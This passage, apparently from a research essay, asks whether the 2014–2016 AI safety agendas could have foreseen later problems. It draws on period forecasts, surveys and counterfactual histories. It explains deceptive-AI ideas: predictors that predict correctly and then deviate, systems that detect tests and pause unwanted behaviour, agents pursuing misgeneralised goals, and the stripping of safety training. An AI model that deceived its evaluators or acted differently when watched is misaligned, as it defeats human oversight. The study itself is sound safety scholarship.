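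Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a network with a better memory and reached 1.42 bits per character on Wikipedia text, still worse than the 1.28 of a conventional program. These figures are not comparable with those of 1999, because the Wikipedia text includes capitals, punctuation and formatting codes. The text came from the Hutter Prize, a contest Hutter funds for compressing Wikipedia. Entrants have to count the size of the decompression program too, since otherwise they could hide the text inside it. Someone posted the abstract of Graves's paper to the prize's mailing list in October 2013, so at least a few people were following both compression and neural networks.

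Even Mahoney, who saw the goal more clearly than almost anybody, did not know whether the contest would lead to AI; the *Rationale* says, "That is not known." Mahoney also left open whether a program can learn language from unlabelled text alone. People learn that the sky is blue by looking at it, but a blind person can learn this by being told, and Mahoney suspected that anything one can test in words can also be learned in words.

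Mahoney's advice on how much data to use turned out to be wrong. The benchmark uses one gigabyte, roughly the language a person reads, hears and produces in a lifetime. Mahoney thought that a much larger collection would lead to worse models, because a program could count how often each phrase occurs instead of learning grammar. Developers of language models later succeeded by training on far more text than anyone could read. An agenda writer who had found the *Rationale* in 2016 and believed all of it would have been right about where language modeling would lead but wrong about how much text it would need.

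People interested in AI safety were just as divided. Karpathy's post led to a discussion on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and MIRI's researchers used. The thread, *[Link]: The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, opens with the statement that strong AI may be near. One commenter calls it a "horrifyingly scary possibility" that a system able to generate text might generate code, and then modify its own. Others reply that Karpathy's network produced only something that looked like code, that his project was one person playing with well-known techniques, and that the result was "in no way a step towards AI".

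In the most careful comment, the writer asks how much understanding to expect from a network that had seen a long stream of programs but never the result of running one, and suggests setting the network a task instead of arguing about how realistic its output looks. Researchers later learned a great deal about language models by setting them tasks. So both the prediction and several sensible reasons for doubting it were available on a forum that some of the authors read. Yann LeCun was already arguing that machines would have to do most of their learning without labels, but he was arguing for unsupervised learning in general, not for learning from text in particular.

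### Dangers peculiar to a predictor

To write a safety agenda for a kind of AI, researchers need to know what problems it would cause, not just that it may work. Little about such problems was on record before the cut-off dates, and most of it is in MIRI's second agenda.

Taylor and colleagues considered giving a system the objective of doing what a trusted human would have done after some thought. They noted that this could still go wrong, for instance if the system performed brain surgery on the human to find out what that was. They also warned that if the network checking a system's answers can judge grammar but not content, the system will learn to write grammatical answers rather than correct ones.

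Taylor and colleagues also imagine a system that writes novels after training on many human novels. Even if it were much less intelligent than its readers, it might fool them by slightly rewriting an old book, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. They discuss training the system to submit a report with each story, listing the works it drew on, and rewarding it for informative reports even when they expose plagiarism. These problems do affect today's language models, but the paper used the novelist to illustrate why oversight is hard, and any other system that is easier to run than to check would have worked as well.

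No document from before 2017 in this search describes the specific danger that janus does, or distinguishes the trained network, the "simulator", from the characters it produces, the "simulacra". Janus makes this distinction because a text predictor can write as one character and then as that character's enemy. A test with one prompt examines one character and may reveal little about the next.

People disagree about how much the agendas lost by lacking the ideas in *Simulators*. Some critics say that a network predicting text solves many problems in ways that resemble no human writer, and that the essay's readers wrongly concluded that language models could never outperform people. Janus's defenders answer that the essay describes a model's output and makes no claim about its internal workings. They also concede that most of the essay is obvious to anyone who has used such a model. If so,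 researching the subject in 2016 might have achieved little more than waiting for the models to exist.

Before GPT, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, studied the limit of prediction in a very abstract form. In late 2016 he published a blog post about the universal prior, the theory of an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power. This predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then combines the programs' predictions according to those weights to predict what comes next.

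Christiano asked readers to imagine people in 2020 using such a predictor to predict a camera's output and basing important economic decisions on the predictions. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later summary of the argument, such beings would have an incentive to alter their universe's output to influence the people relying on the predictions. They could predict correctly for years to gain weight in the predictor, then deviate when it mattered.

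*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* brings the idea closer to imitation. In its example, people use an ideal predictor to find out what a human in a sealed room would write after thinking for a year. But the predictor still learns from a stream of sensor data rather than a body of text, and the argument doesn't depend on language.

Christiano's post shows that safety researchers did not ignore prediction altogether, but it appeared four months after the last of the four agendas, so their authors can't be expected to have read it. People also dispute whether the hidden beings would ever win the vote, and a network trained on web pages is very different from a predictor that considers every possible program.

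By the end of 2016, the idea that perfect text prediction requires intelligence was available. The evidence that training would reach that level was mixed, and there was almost no account of what would be dangerous about it. A critic who says researchers should have foreseen this needs to specify which of these three things they should have foreseen.

### Learned goals before they had a name

The usual illustration of a learned goal that departs from the training objective is evolution, as in Soares and Fallenstein's remark about contraceptives.

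The earliest known use of this comparison in connection with AI is a message Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* reprints the message, in which Wei Dai asked why people are no longer faithful servants of their genes. Genes had given people built-in desires, but birth control made these easy to bypass. Genes had also given people a willingness to learn philosophies that favour having children, but those philosophies were losing their hold. Wei Dai argued that a superintelligence would find it just as trivial to bypass whatever desires its designers built in, and might find their reasons for being friendly to humans as silly as many people now find the command to fill the earth.

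Yudkowsky ran the SL4 list, so at least one author of the 2016 agendas could realistically have seen the message. But Wei Dai writes that it went mostly unnoticed and that MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. Wei Dai remembers hearing people discuss the idea at a MIRI workshop and thinking it was new. If Wei Dai had forgotten writing the message, nobody else can fairly be expected to have remembered it. The message also differs from the modern worry, because it is about a mind that reasons its way out of its built-in desires and does not discuss how training might instil the wrong desires in the first place.

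Arbital's *Optimization daemons* comes much closer. Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote many articles on AI safety. According to this one, a process that searches hard enough for something that works may produce something that itself searches, in pursuit of its own goals. The article calls the result a daemon. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI heavily optimizes one of its internal parts until a daemon takes over, and the daemon's goal is to maximize something that used to be correlated with the amount of available memory.

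Arbital lists four ways to be safe, at least one of which should hold wherever optimization takes place:

- the optimization is too weak to produce a daemon;
- the thing being optimized is too simple to contain one;
- the AI understands the problem well enough to avoid it;
- any thinking parts that the AI creates share all of its goals and safety features.

According to the article, optimization in all existing systems was too weak to produce a daemon, and a small, simple network without loops would probably never produce one. The second claim did not cover the text generators of the time, which were recurrent networks and so had loops. Sutskever and colleagues had written in 2011 that such a network's internal states could perform general computation.

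It is unclear whether this article came before or after MIRI's second agenda. The page has no date, and LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* says only that the article was published "probably in 2016". Yudkowsky co-wrote the agenda, so a version from the spring, but not one from the autumn, would show that one of its authors knew of the problem and that the agenda left it out without giving a reason. An archived copy or an edit history could show which came first, and a critic should look for one before accusing anybody. The next items in LessWrong Wiki's history are two posts about daemons that Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, wrote at MIRI in February 2017.

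Taylor and colleagues came close to describing the problem in the agenda itself. They wrote that it is hard to see, even in principle, how anyone could be confident that a system is learning our true goals and not "a superficially similar set of goals" that might differ from them only in cases nobody has yet discovered. In response, they proposed systems that ask for help when their training leaves a case open, and systems that imitate people. They were writing about systems that people deliberately train to learn human values, and did not extend the point to a system trained on a correct reward for some ordinary task, although the same reasoning applies.

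Evan Hubinger and colleagues made that extension in a 2019 paper that renamed daemons "mesa-optimizers". The Alignment Forum's *Mesa Optimization* explains that the optimizing process is now gradient descent, the ordinary method of adjusting a network's connections, and that the model it produces may also be an optimizer. Even if the training is aimed at exactly what the developers want, the trained model will not typically aim at the same thing. In 2016 the authors' colleagues, and perhaps the authors themselves, were discussing the idea, but mostly as a fact about evolution or superintelligent machines, and nobody had yet asked whether it applied to ordinary training.

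### The other four cases

People had warned about deliberate misuse well before the 2016 agendas, as Russell and colleagues' passages on weapons and cyberattacks show. In May 2016 Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy released *Unethical Research*, which noted that computer security depends on people publishing attacks as well as defences. AI safety researchers had written hundreds of papers on building safe machines, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how someone might build a malevolent one. Their paper came out only six weeks before *Concrete Problems*, too late to fault *Concrete Problems* for not addressing it. *Special Projects* appeared on OpenAI's website on 28 July 2016, five weeks after *Concrete Problems*. Two of its four proposed projects concern misuse: detecting whether someone is secretly using a breakthrough AI system, and defending computers against hackers who use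 AI. Its three named authors are Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who was also the first author of *Concrete Problems*. Amodei was therefore recruiting people to work on misuse within weeks of leaving it to others in *Concrete Problems*, so the omission looks like a choice about that paper rather than a failure to notice. All these warnings involve governments, hackers or secretive laboratories, not ordinary customers using a chatbot.

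Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, set a clear precedent for measuring dangerous capabilities. Bostrom proposed "tripwires", diagnostic tests that developers run on a system, possibly without its knowledge, and that shut it down at any sign of dangerous activity. By suggesting that the system might not know about the tests, he anticipated the present difficulty with models that can tell a test from real use. All four groups could be expected to know the book, and Taylor and colleagues mention it in their introduction. But Bostrom was thinking of a single project monitoring a system that might soon become superintelligent, which is different from routinely testing many commercial models for abilities such as hacking or helping with weapons.

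The search found no warning from before 2017 that later training could remove a model's safety training. Researchers had known since 1989 that a network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned on the old one, and by 2014 they routinely downloaded trained image networks and adapted them to other purposes. The closest thing to a warning is Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (December 2015), which argued that publishing AI research would help careless builders as much as careful ones. But Alexander was worried about people who never add precautions, not people who remove them. Under the older patent test, a critic would need something from the time that pointed towards combining these two facts. There was little to suggest doing so, because nobody had yet released a model with safety training worth removing.

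The moral status of AI systems is the opposite case. *Superintelligence* has a passage on "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious simulated minds and then mistreats or deletes them. In October 2014 Brian Tomasik published *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, in which he argued that the RL programs of the day already had a very small but nonzero ethical importance, and that this might grow as industry used more of them. Both appeared before the first of the four agendas. Tomasik's argument is about reinforcement learning, which most of the authors expected to lead to advanced AI, so the later success of language models can't explain why none of the agendas mentioned moral status. The authors may still have had a good reason to leave it out, since in 2014 it was hard to name an experiment that would show whether a program could suffer.

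| Case | Item | Date and venue | Agendas it preceded | Could the authors be expected to know it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Mahoney | 1999, AI conference | All four | Not the paper, but MIRI knew Hutter's related theory |
| Text prediction | Sutskever and colleagues | 2011, machine-learning conference | All four | Yes, for *Concrete Problems* |
| Text prediction | Karpathy | May 2015, blog | Both from 2016 | Yes |
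| Text prediction | Jozefowicz and colleagues | February 2016, Google paper | Both from 2016 | Yes, especially Amodei and Olah |
| Text prediction | Christiano | Late 2016, blog | None | No |
| Learned goals | Wei Dai | December 2003, mailing list | All four | Hardly, since its author had forgotten it |
| Learned goals | Arbital | Probably 2016, online encyclopedia | Uncertain | Yudkowsky, if it came early enough |
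| Misuse | Pistono and Yampolskiy | May 2016, preprint | Both from 2016 | Too recent to count for much |
| Misuse | OpenAI's *Special Projects* | July 2016, company website | None | No, though Amodei co-wrote it |
| Measurement | Bostrom on tripwires | July 2014, book | All four | Yes |
| Removal of safety training | Nothing found | – | – | – |
| Moral status | Bostrom on mind crime | July 2014, book | All four | Yes |
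| Moral status | Tomasik | October 2014, preprint | All four | Perhaps |

### Warnings that have not come true

Everything in the table is there because of what happened later, so a fair search also has to look for warnings that failed.

In March 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan responded to Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI on the blog EconLog (Caplan 2016), and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. He wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years after an AI passed a Turing test with no holds barred, covering every human ability that can be tested in an hour's conversation. He would also be pretty shocked if AI got that far at all before the end of the world. His reason was that a machine has to be strictly superhuman to pass as human.

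In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and with a human took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes with a member of the public is a far easier test than Yudkowsky's hour, so the two years may not have begun. Even if they began with that experiment, they would not end until March 2027. The other half of the comment looks less accurate, because machines have come much closer to passing such a test than Yudkowsky thought likely while the world was still intact.

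Elon Musk gave a firmer date in November 2014, when he wrote in an online comment that soon disappeared that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was five years away, or ten at most. The ten years ended in November 2024 without an AI disaster of the kind he seemed to have in mind. But his wording is so vague that a generous reader could count a fatal car crash or a cyberattack as fulfilling the prediction.

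Other warnings have not been tested and may never be. Christiano's scheming beings are supposed to live inside an ideal predictor, which nobody has built. The kind of malevolent machine that Pistono and Yampolskiy thought might wipe out humanity does not exist either, and they did not say when to expect it.

The comments under Caplan's post roughly show the mix of views a reader faced in 2016, though they are not a random sample. A dozen people took part. One compared AI to a new human species wiping out the Neanderthals, another feared software bugs in a machine with no reset switch, and a third expected superhuman AI within five years of human-level AI and could imagine many ways for it to kill a billion people. Another multiplied four 50% probabilities and got a 6% chance that any of this was a problem. Nobody mentioned text generators or the removal of safeguards. Caplan, the sceptic,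 came nearest to one of the six cases by predicting that many governments would build nasty AIs on purpose.

None of the disasters has happened, but hardly anyone in the thread attached a date to one, so the predictions cannot count as failures either. Caplan complained at the time that Yudkowsky had not given a probability and a time frame. The few sentences about text that might write code came with no better evidence than the many about machines that would kill everyone, so an agenda writer in 2016 had no obvious way of telling which warnings were most likely to come true and should be followed up.

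## What laboratories planned and experts forecast in 2014–2016

By 2016 a diligent reader could have found the idea that text prediction might lead to general intelligence, among dozens of other ideas about where AI was going. How much attention it deserved depended on its chances relative to those of deep RL. Laboratories' announced plans and researchers' forecasts from the time give a rough idea of those chances.

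### Atari and Go

In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, presented a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. For each situation and each joystick move, its neural network estimated how many points would eventually follow. After every move, training shifted the estimate towards

*r* + *γ* × (estimate for the best move in the next situation)

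where *r* is the points just won and *γ* is a number slightly below 1, so that later points count a little less. If a shot wins 10 points and the best next move looks worth 50, then with a *γ* of 0.99 the shot is worth 59.5. In this way the value of scoring gradually spreads back to the moves that make scoring possible.

Google bought the company in 2014. By February 2015 the program had played 49 games, and it outperformed professional testers on 47% of them after hundreds of hours of practice, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The same untrained network, with the same settings, could learn many games, but a separate copy had to be trained for each one.

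In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict human players' moves in recorded games, then improved it with reinforcement learning by having versions of the program play each other. Netimperative's *Battle of the brains* (2016) quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, asking whether DeepMind could achieve this through reinforcement learning alone. DeepMind did so by the end of 2017 with AlphaGo Zero.

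In 2026 AlphaGo's training looks familiar, because language models also learn to predict what people did and are then improved with RL. But LeCun mentioned AlphaGo's reliance on human games as a weakness, and DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis stressed that the goal was to beat the best players, "not just mimic them". In 2016 it was natural to expect that RL would soon make human data unnecessary, and for Go this was correct.

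### What the laboratories set out to build

On 20 June 2016, a day before *Concrete Problems* appeared, OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals. It would measure progress by how well an agent achieved its user's goals in many environments, including games, robotics and language tasks. These would come from OpenAI Gym, its collection of practice environments for RL. It also announced three projects:

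- a household robot, made from off-the-shelf hardware, that could do basic housework;
- an agent that could carry out a complex task described in words, and ask for clarification if the task was ambiguous;
- a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games.

The office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* was very similar to something a leading laboratory had just promised to build, although the example may look quaint now. John Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, worked at that laboratory.

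For its language project, OpenAI wrote that supervised methods for translating and answering questions looked promising, but that no algorithm could yet hold a conversation, fully understand a document or follow complex instructions. It expected to need new "learning algorithms and paradigms" for these tasks, and the project was not a plan for a large text predictor.

Facebook was also building game-playing programs. LeCun reported in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, that his laboratory had won a 2016 competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom and had released software for research on StarCraft. It had also been working on Go, but AlphaGo succeeded first.

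People who regularly forecast AI progress were watching the same things. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, published 13 forecasts in early 2017 and scored them a year later. Nine were about game-playing agents and none was about language models. Brundage (2018) recounts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* that he extended the trend in Atari scores and expected the best median score to reach 300–500% of a professional tester's by the end of 2017, up from about 150% in 2016. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, though it used far more computing power than earlier programs. He also gave a 70% chance that a program would clearly surpass humans at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player has to do many things right before scoring at all, but none reliably did.

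### The cake and the cherry

In *L'apprentissage Profond* (2016), the slides of his opening lecture at the Collège de France in Paris, LeCun gave an explanation for why games like that are hard. He compared three kinds of learning by how much information the machine has to predict. In RL, it predicts an occasional reward, which carries a few bits. In supervised learning, it predicts a label of 10 to 10,000 bits for each example. In unsupervised learning, it predicts some parts of its input from others, which can amount to millions of bits. LeCun called RL the cherry, supervised learning the icing and unsupervised learning the cake.

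The lecture took place on 4 February 2016, the earliest dated use of the analogy found in a search. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) traces it to a keynote in December 2016, after all four agendas, so a critic who relied on that date would wrongly conclude that the analogy came too late for the two 2016 agendas to consider. LeCun also repeated it in public in March, when someone wrote after AlphaGo's victory that true AI no longer needed any big breakthroughs. According to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*, he called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong". He had already used the analogy in the lecture a month before the match, which is evidence against attributing it to resentment that Facebook had lost the race to master Go.

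The reasoning behind the analogy dates back to at least 2014, when Geoffrey Hinton posted a calculation on Reddit that LeCun quotes. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning has to set the strengths of about 10⁵ synapses per second. Only what we see, hear and feel supplies that much information. The result of a game of Go gives at most one bit, however long the game lasts. A novel of 500,000 characters gives about 500,000 bits, at roughly one bit per character, which is in line with Shannon's estimate for English.

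An agenda writer who accepted all this would still not have arrived at language models. LeCun's main example was predicting the next frames of a video, and he admitted that nobody knew how to do unsupervised learning well, or even how to formulate the problem. When a ball might roll left or right, a network trained to minimise its average error predicts a mixture of the two, producing a blurred picture. Text largely avoids this difficulty because a network can give "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, then pick one. Text generators of the time already worked this way, but the importance of this is much easier to see in hindsight. LeCun's description of a talk in November 2016 mentioned learning from raw data "such as video or text" (Payne, 2016, *Yann LeCun*), but all four agendas were out by then.

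LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had taught the relevant technique at a large machine-learning conference in December 2015. *Deep Learning* (Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, 2015) describes networks that predict every item in a sequence from all the earlier ones, as language models do. It also gives two reasons for caution. Such a network trains on real sequences but must continue from its own output when generating, so its errors can compound. The three researchers also thought that models which "cheat" by relying on surface statistics would fail in unfamiliar situations, whereas people have a better internal model of causes. A reader could reasonably have concluded that predicting text would produce fluent writing without much understanding.

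Others doubted the analogy itself, and the dispute was far from settled when the agendas came out. *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argued that people do surprisingly little unsupervised learning after a few important early stages. DeepMind researchers answered the December keynote with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, meaning that an agent can receive many reward signals, not just one at the end. In 2017 Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley supported this point with a method that treats whatever an agent achieved as if it had been the goal, so the agent learns even from failed attempts.

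### What 352 researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) contains the best record of wider opinion, a survey that was under way when *Concrete Problems* appeared. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, the researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied.

Respondents also estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each person received four tasks at random. Some named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave its chances of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Levermore (2023) judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table gives the median answers to both versions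 of the question for ten tasks, along with Levermore's verdicts.

| Task | Year with an even chance | Chance by 2026 | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time | 2021 | 70% | No |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2021 | 50% | Yes |
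| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2023 | 25% | No |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 50% | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | No |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 50% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | 50% | Yes |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 1% | No |

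The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Experts asked for a year gave AI an even chance of writing the school essay by 2023, while those asked for a probability gave it only a 25% chance by 2026. Grace and colleagues reported a combined date of 2026. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so a critic can make the experts look almost exactly right or badly wrong by choosing which version to quote.

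The effect was even larger for general AI. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Researchers gave a 50% chance within 122 years when the question was instead about machines being able to take over every occupation, even though that should come no later. An agenda writer could have used such answers to support almost any view about how long there was to prepare.

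### How the forecasts turned out

Levermore used the answers from people who had named years. By that reckoning, the researchers expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to have happened by February 2023, and 10 had. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

with an outcome of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come sooner.

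Levermore found that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers had given each of four game-playing tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by 2021, but by February 2023 AI had achieved only the poker task. They had expected AI to write simple Python, answer open-ended questions and answer questions without a definite answer in 2026, but it could already do all three.

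These verdicts depend partly on judgement. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, another look back at the survey, counts school essays as achieved in 2022, but Levermore does not. Levermore also marks the Atari task as unmet, although *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a follow-up survey, cites a paper on Agent57, a DeepMind program that passed the usual human benchmark on Atari. Language models have since passed the essay and translation milestones by almost any standard. AI has also proved theorems of a kind that the median researcher did not expect until the 2060s, but people had proposed most of them.

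The pattern fits the view that researchers were somewhat too impressed by games. But the samples are small, with only 24 people answering the StarCraft question in either version. The researchers may also have expected RL to drive progress with text as well as games. Grace and colleagues did not ask which method would lead to general AI.

Respondents also estimated how much AI's progress had depended on computing and data. In the decade before the survey, the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20. AI Impacts reports that the median respondent would have expected half as much progress if the cost had fallen only by a factor of five, and 40% less progress if half as much effort had gone into larger and more available datasets. Many researchers therefore already believed that AI owed much of its progress to more computing and more data. Anyone who shared this view had reason to take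 an interest in methods that could learn from data without labels.

### Public statements and private beliefs

OpenAI's goals can't be taken as a full account of what its founders believed. A new laboratory publishes its plans partly to attract staff, and OpenAI warned that the details might change. It said its current ideas would not be enough, and reserved a significant share of its research for new ones, especially those that didn't fit its current worldview. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four people who signed the goals, had co-written the 2011 remark about text compression and intelligence. The goals don't mention this idea, but that is little evidence that he had abandoned it. Similarly, LeCun's laboratory kept building game-playing programs while he told audiences that reinforcement learning was only the cherry on the cake.

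The survey has a similar weakness, since the people who answered had on average fewer citations than those who did not (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues consider these differences small, and neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected general AI. The region where respondents had been undergraduates mattered more. Those from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Yet more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher. An agenda writer who asked a few colleagues in California could easily have mistaken their opinion for that of the whole field.

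### The odds in June 2016

No survey from these years gives a probability that language models would be the main source of general ability in AI, so a critic has to estimate what a well-informed author could have believed. The estimate is easier to make in two parts. The first is the probability that unsupervised prediction of any kind would supply most of the ability. Hinton and LeCun both argued for it, so putting the probability below 20% would have meant dismissing two of the field's leading researchers. But nobody knew how to do it well, while RL was winning at Go, so more than about 60% would have been hard to defend. The second is the probability that, if prediction did supply most of the ability, the data would be text rather than video, images or a robot's sensor readings. Somewhere between 15% and 40% seems reasonable, because text had produced some striking results but LeCun himself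 favored video.

Multiplying the low figures gives 3% and multiplying the high ones gives 24%. The upper end is more suspect, because the estimate comes from someone who knows what happened. Correcting for a shift of 11 points, as in Fischhoff's experiments, would lower 24% to 13%. The range should be even lower for the two agendas from the winter of 2014–2015, because Karpathy's post, the large Google language models and the cake lecture all came later.

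An author in June 2016 could therefore reasonably have given RL much better odds than language models. Those odds would have justified spending most of one's effort on RL, but not all of it. Suppose an author gave RL a 60% chance and language models 10%, and expected equal harm from each. By the formula for comparing an omitted problem with the weakest one on the list, a problem about language models would have deserved a place only if it offered more than six times the research gain for the same effort. The earliest work on a neglected subject sometimes achieves that, but work on language models probably would not have, because hardly anyone could yet say what would be dangerous about a text predictor.

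As a precaution, the authors could have gone through their list and asked which problems would still arise, and which new ones might appear, if a system got its abilities from prediction instead of reward. That would have taken perhaps a week, whereas a proper research problem takes several researcher-years, so even a 3% chance that such systems would be developed would have justified it.

Amodei and colleagues granted that other kinds of AI were possible, but they focused on supervised and reinforcement learning, which LeCun compared to the icing and the cherry on a cake made of unsupervised learning. A month later, Taylor and colleagues went further by asking questions about imitation.

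## Which gaps would exist had deep reinforcement learning stayed dominant

To find out which of the six omissions are paradigm gaps, a critic has to imagine that deep RL, instead of text prediction, had produced the leading systems. The critic can partly check the result, because since late 2024 developers have again trained their leading language models heavily with RL.

### A history in which text stalls

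Suppose that language models stop improving after 2018, the year of the first GPT. Larger networks trained on more text write smoother sentences, but they never learn to do arithmetic or write working programs. This fits the 2016 expectation of OpenAI, a leading laboratory, that a machine would need new kinds of learning algorithm to hold a conversation. Agents trained by trial and error in games and on robots take the lead instead.

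That last sentence assumes another change to history, since RL would not have succeeded just because training on text failed. Actual RL research partly succeeded. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2. Later that year DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human players of StarCraft II, though each program could play only one game.

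Generalist agents came later. Gato, a single DeepMind network from 2022, handled about 600 tasks, from Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm, but it learned them by predicting recorded examples, much as a language model does. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent of 2023 is closer to the scenario, because it trained by RL on an enormous range of simulated tasks until it could work out unfamiliar ones within minutes. The scenario needs such agents to keep improving until they can run a household or a company's computers, which is a large addition if the counterfactual is meant to change as little history as possible.

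Had deep reinforcement learning stayed dominant, safety research would probably have grown out of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, eight small puzzles that Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in November 2017. In each, an agent moves around a grid to collect a reward it can see, while a score hidden from it measures whether it did what its designers wanted. In one puzzle, a box blocks the way, and the agent should avoid pushing it into a corner where it can't be retrieved. In another, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut but is sometimes away. The researchers tried two deep RL methods, and neither solved the puzzles satisfactorily.

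*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes puzzles for four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. None of its puzzles is about misuse, dangerous capabilities, the removal of safety training or moral status. Some of these topics are hard to study in a gridworld, so their absence is weak evidence that researchers had overlooked them. Still, specialists who took RL for granted and had another year to think produced much the same list, so these gaps might also have lasted a while if deep RL had stayed dominant.

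### The six cases in that world

Leaving out text prediction as a route to general AI would have done no harm in this scenario, which by definition excludes that route.

Learned goals are a very different case, because some of the best demonstrations come from RL agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a simple game in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and used up one key on each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up every key was always a good idea. When the experimenters then tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept competently collecting keys it had no use for, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

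Making the agent more capable would not fix this. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent that plans with two components, one that predicts the outcomes of actions and one that rates those outcomes. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but if the ratings are slightly off, they also make it more effective at achieving the wrong thing. Ngo and colleagues leave open whether networks trained only on prediction could acquire goals in this way, though they cite some evidence for it. So the omission would matter at least as much if deep RL had stayed dominant as it does now.

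Misuse would take another form, because a game-trained agent could not explain an attack to anybody. But whoever trains the agent chooses its reward, so an agent that learned to defend a simulated computer network could learn to attack one if somebody reversed the score. Russell and colleagues' examples, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, fit this world well. Writing a reward and running the training takes skill and computing power, so the danger would come mainly from governments and organised criminals, at least until someone built the agent OpenAI promised in 2016, which would carry out tasks described in words.

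Developers need to measure dangerous capabilities in any powerful system. This might be easier for RL agents, because developers choose the tasks and so know what the agents have practised. Hendrycks and colleagues considered unexpected abilities a new problem that came with large pretrained models. But an agent that can work out unfamiliar tasks within minutes would pose the same problem, since nobody can list everything it might learn to do.

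A system also doesn't need language to behave differently during a test. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some evolved to detect when the researchers were evaluating them and paused their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended.

The problem of people removing safety training depends much more on how developers build language models. A language model learns how to do harm during pretraining, before its developers train it to refuse, so it still has that knowledge if someone undoes the refusal training. An agent like OpenAI Five has no such knowledge to uncover, because it learned only Dota. But if developers had trained a general household agent with a penalty for breaking things and then released copies, a buyer might have been able to train it further without the penalty while preserving most of its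 skills.

The moral status of AI systems would be as serious an omission as it is now, because Tomasik's 2014 argument was already about RL programs. But the public might be less interested in it, because no agent would tell its users about its feelings.

### Starting from a different change

A critic who imagines eight years of alternative history is free to choose many of its details, and those choices can easily decide the verdict. In the household agent example, the removal of safety training hardly matters unless laboratories release copies of the agent. One safeguard is to repeat the exercise starting from other changes to history and see which answers stay the same.

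In one alternative, text prediction works as well as it did in reality, but RL agents reach general ability a few years earlier, perhaps because realistic simulations suddenly take far less compute. In another, networks learn to predict video, as LeCun hoped, and developers then adapt these networks to control robots.

| Omission | What would make it matter | Text stalls and agents lead | Agents succeed before text does | Video prediction succeeds instead of text |
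|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Text-trained networks become general | No | Later | No, but the agendas would have missed video prediction in the same way |
| Learned goals | An agent pursues something that accompanied reward in training | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the robots learn tasks |
| Deliberate misuse | People direct a working system against others | Yes, mostly skilled groups | Yes, mostly skilled groups at first | Yes, including faked video |
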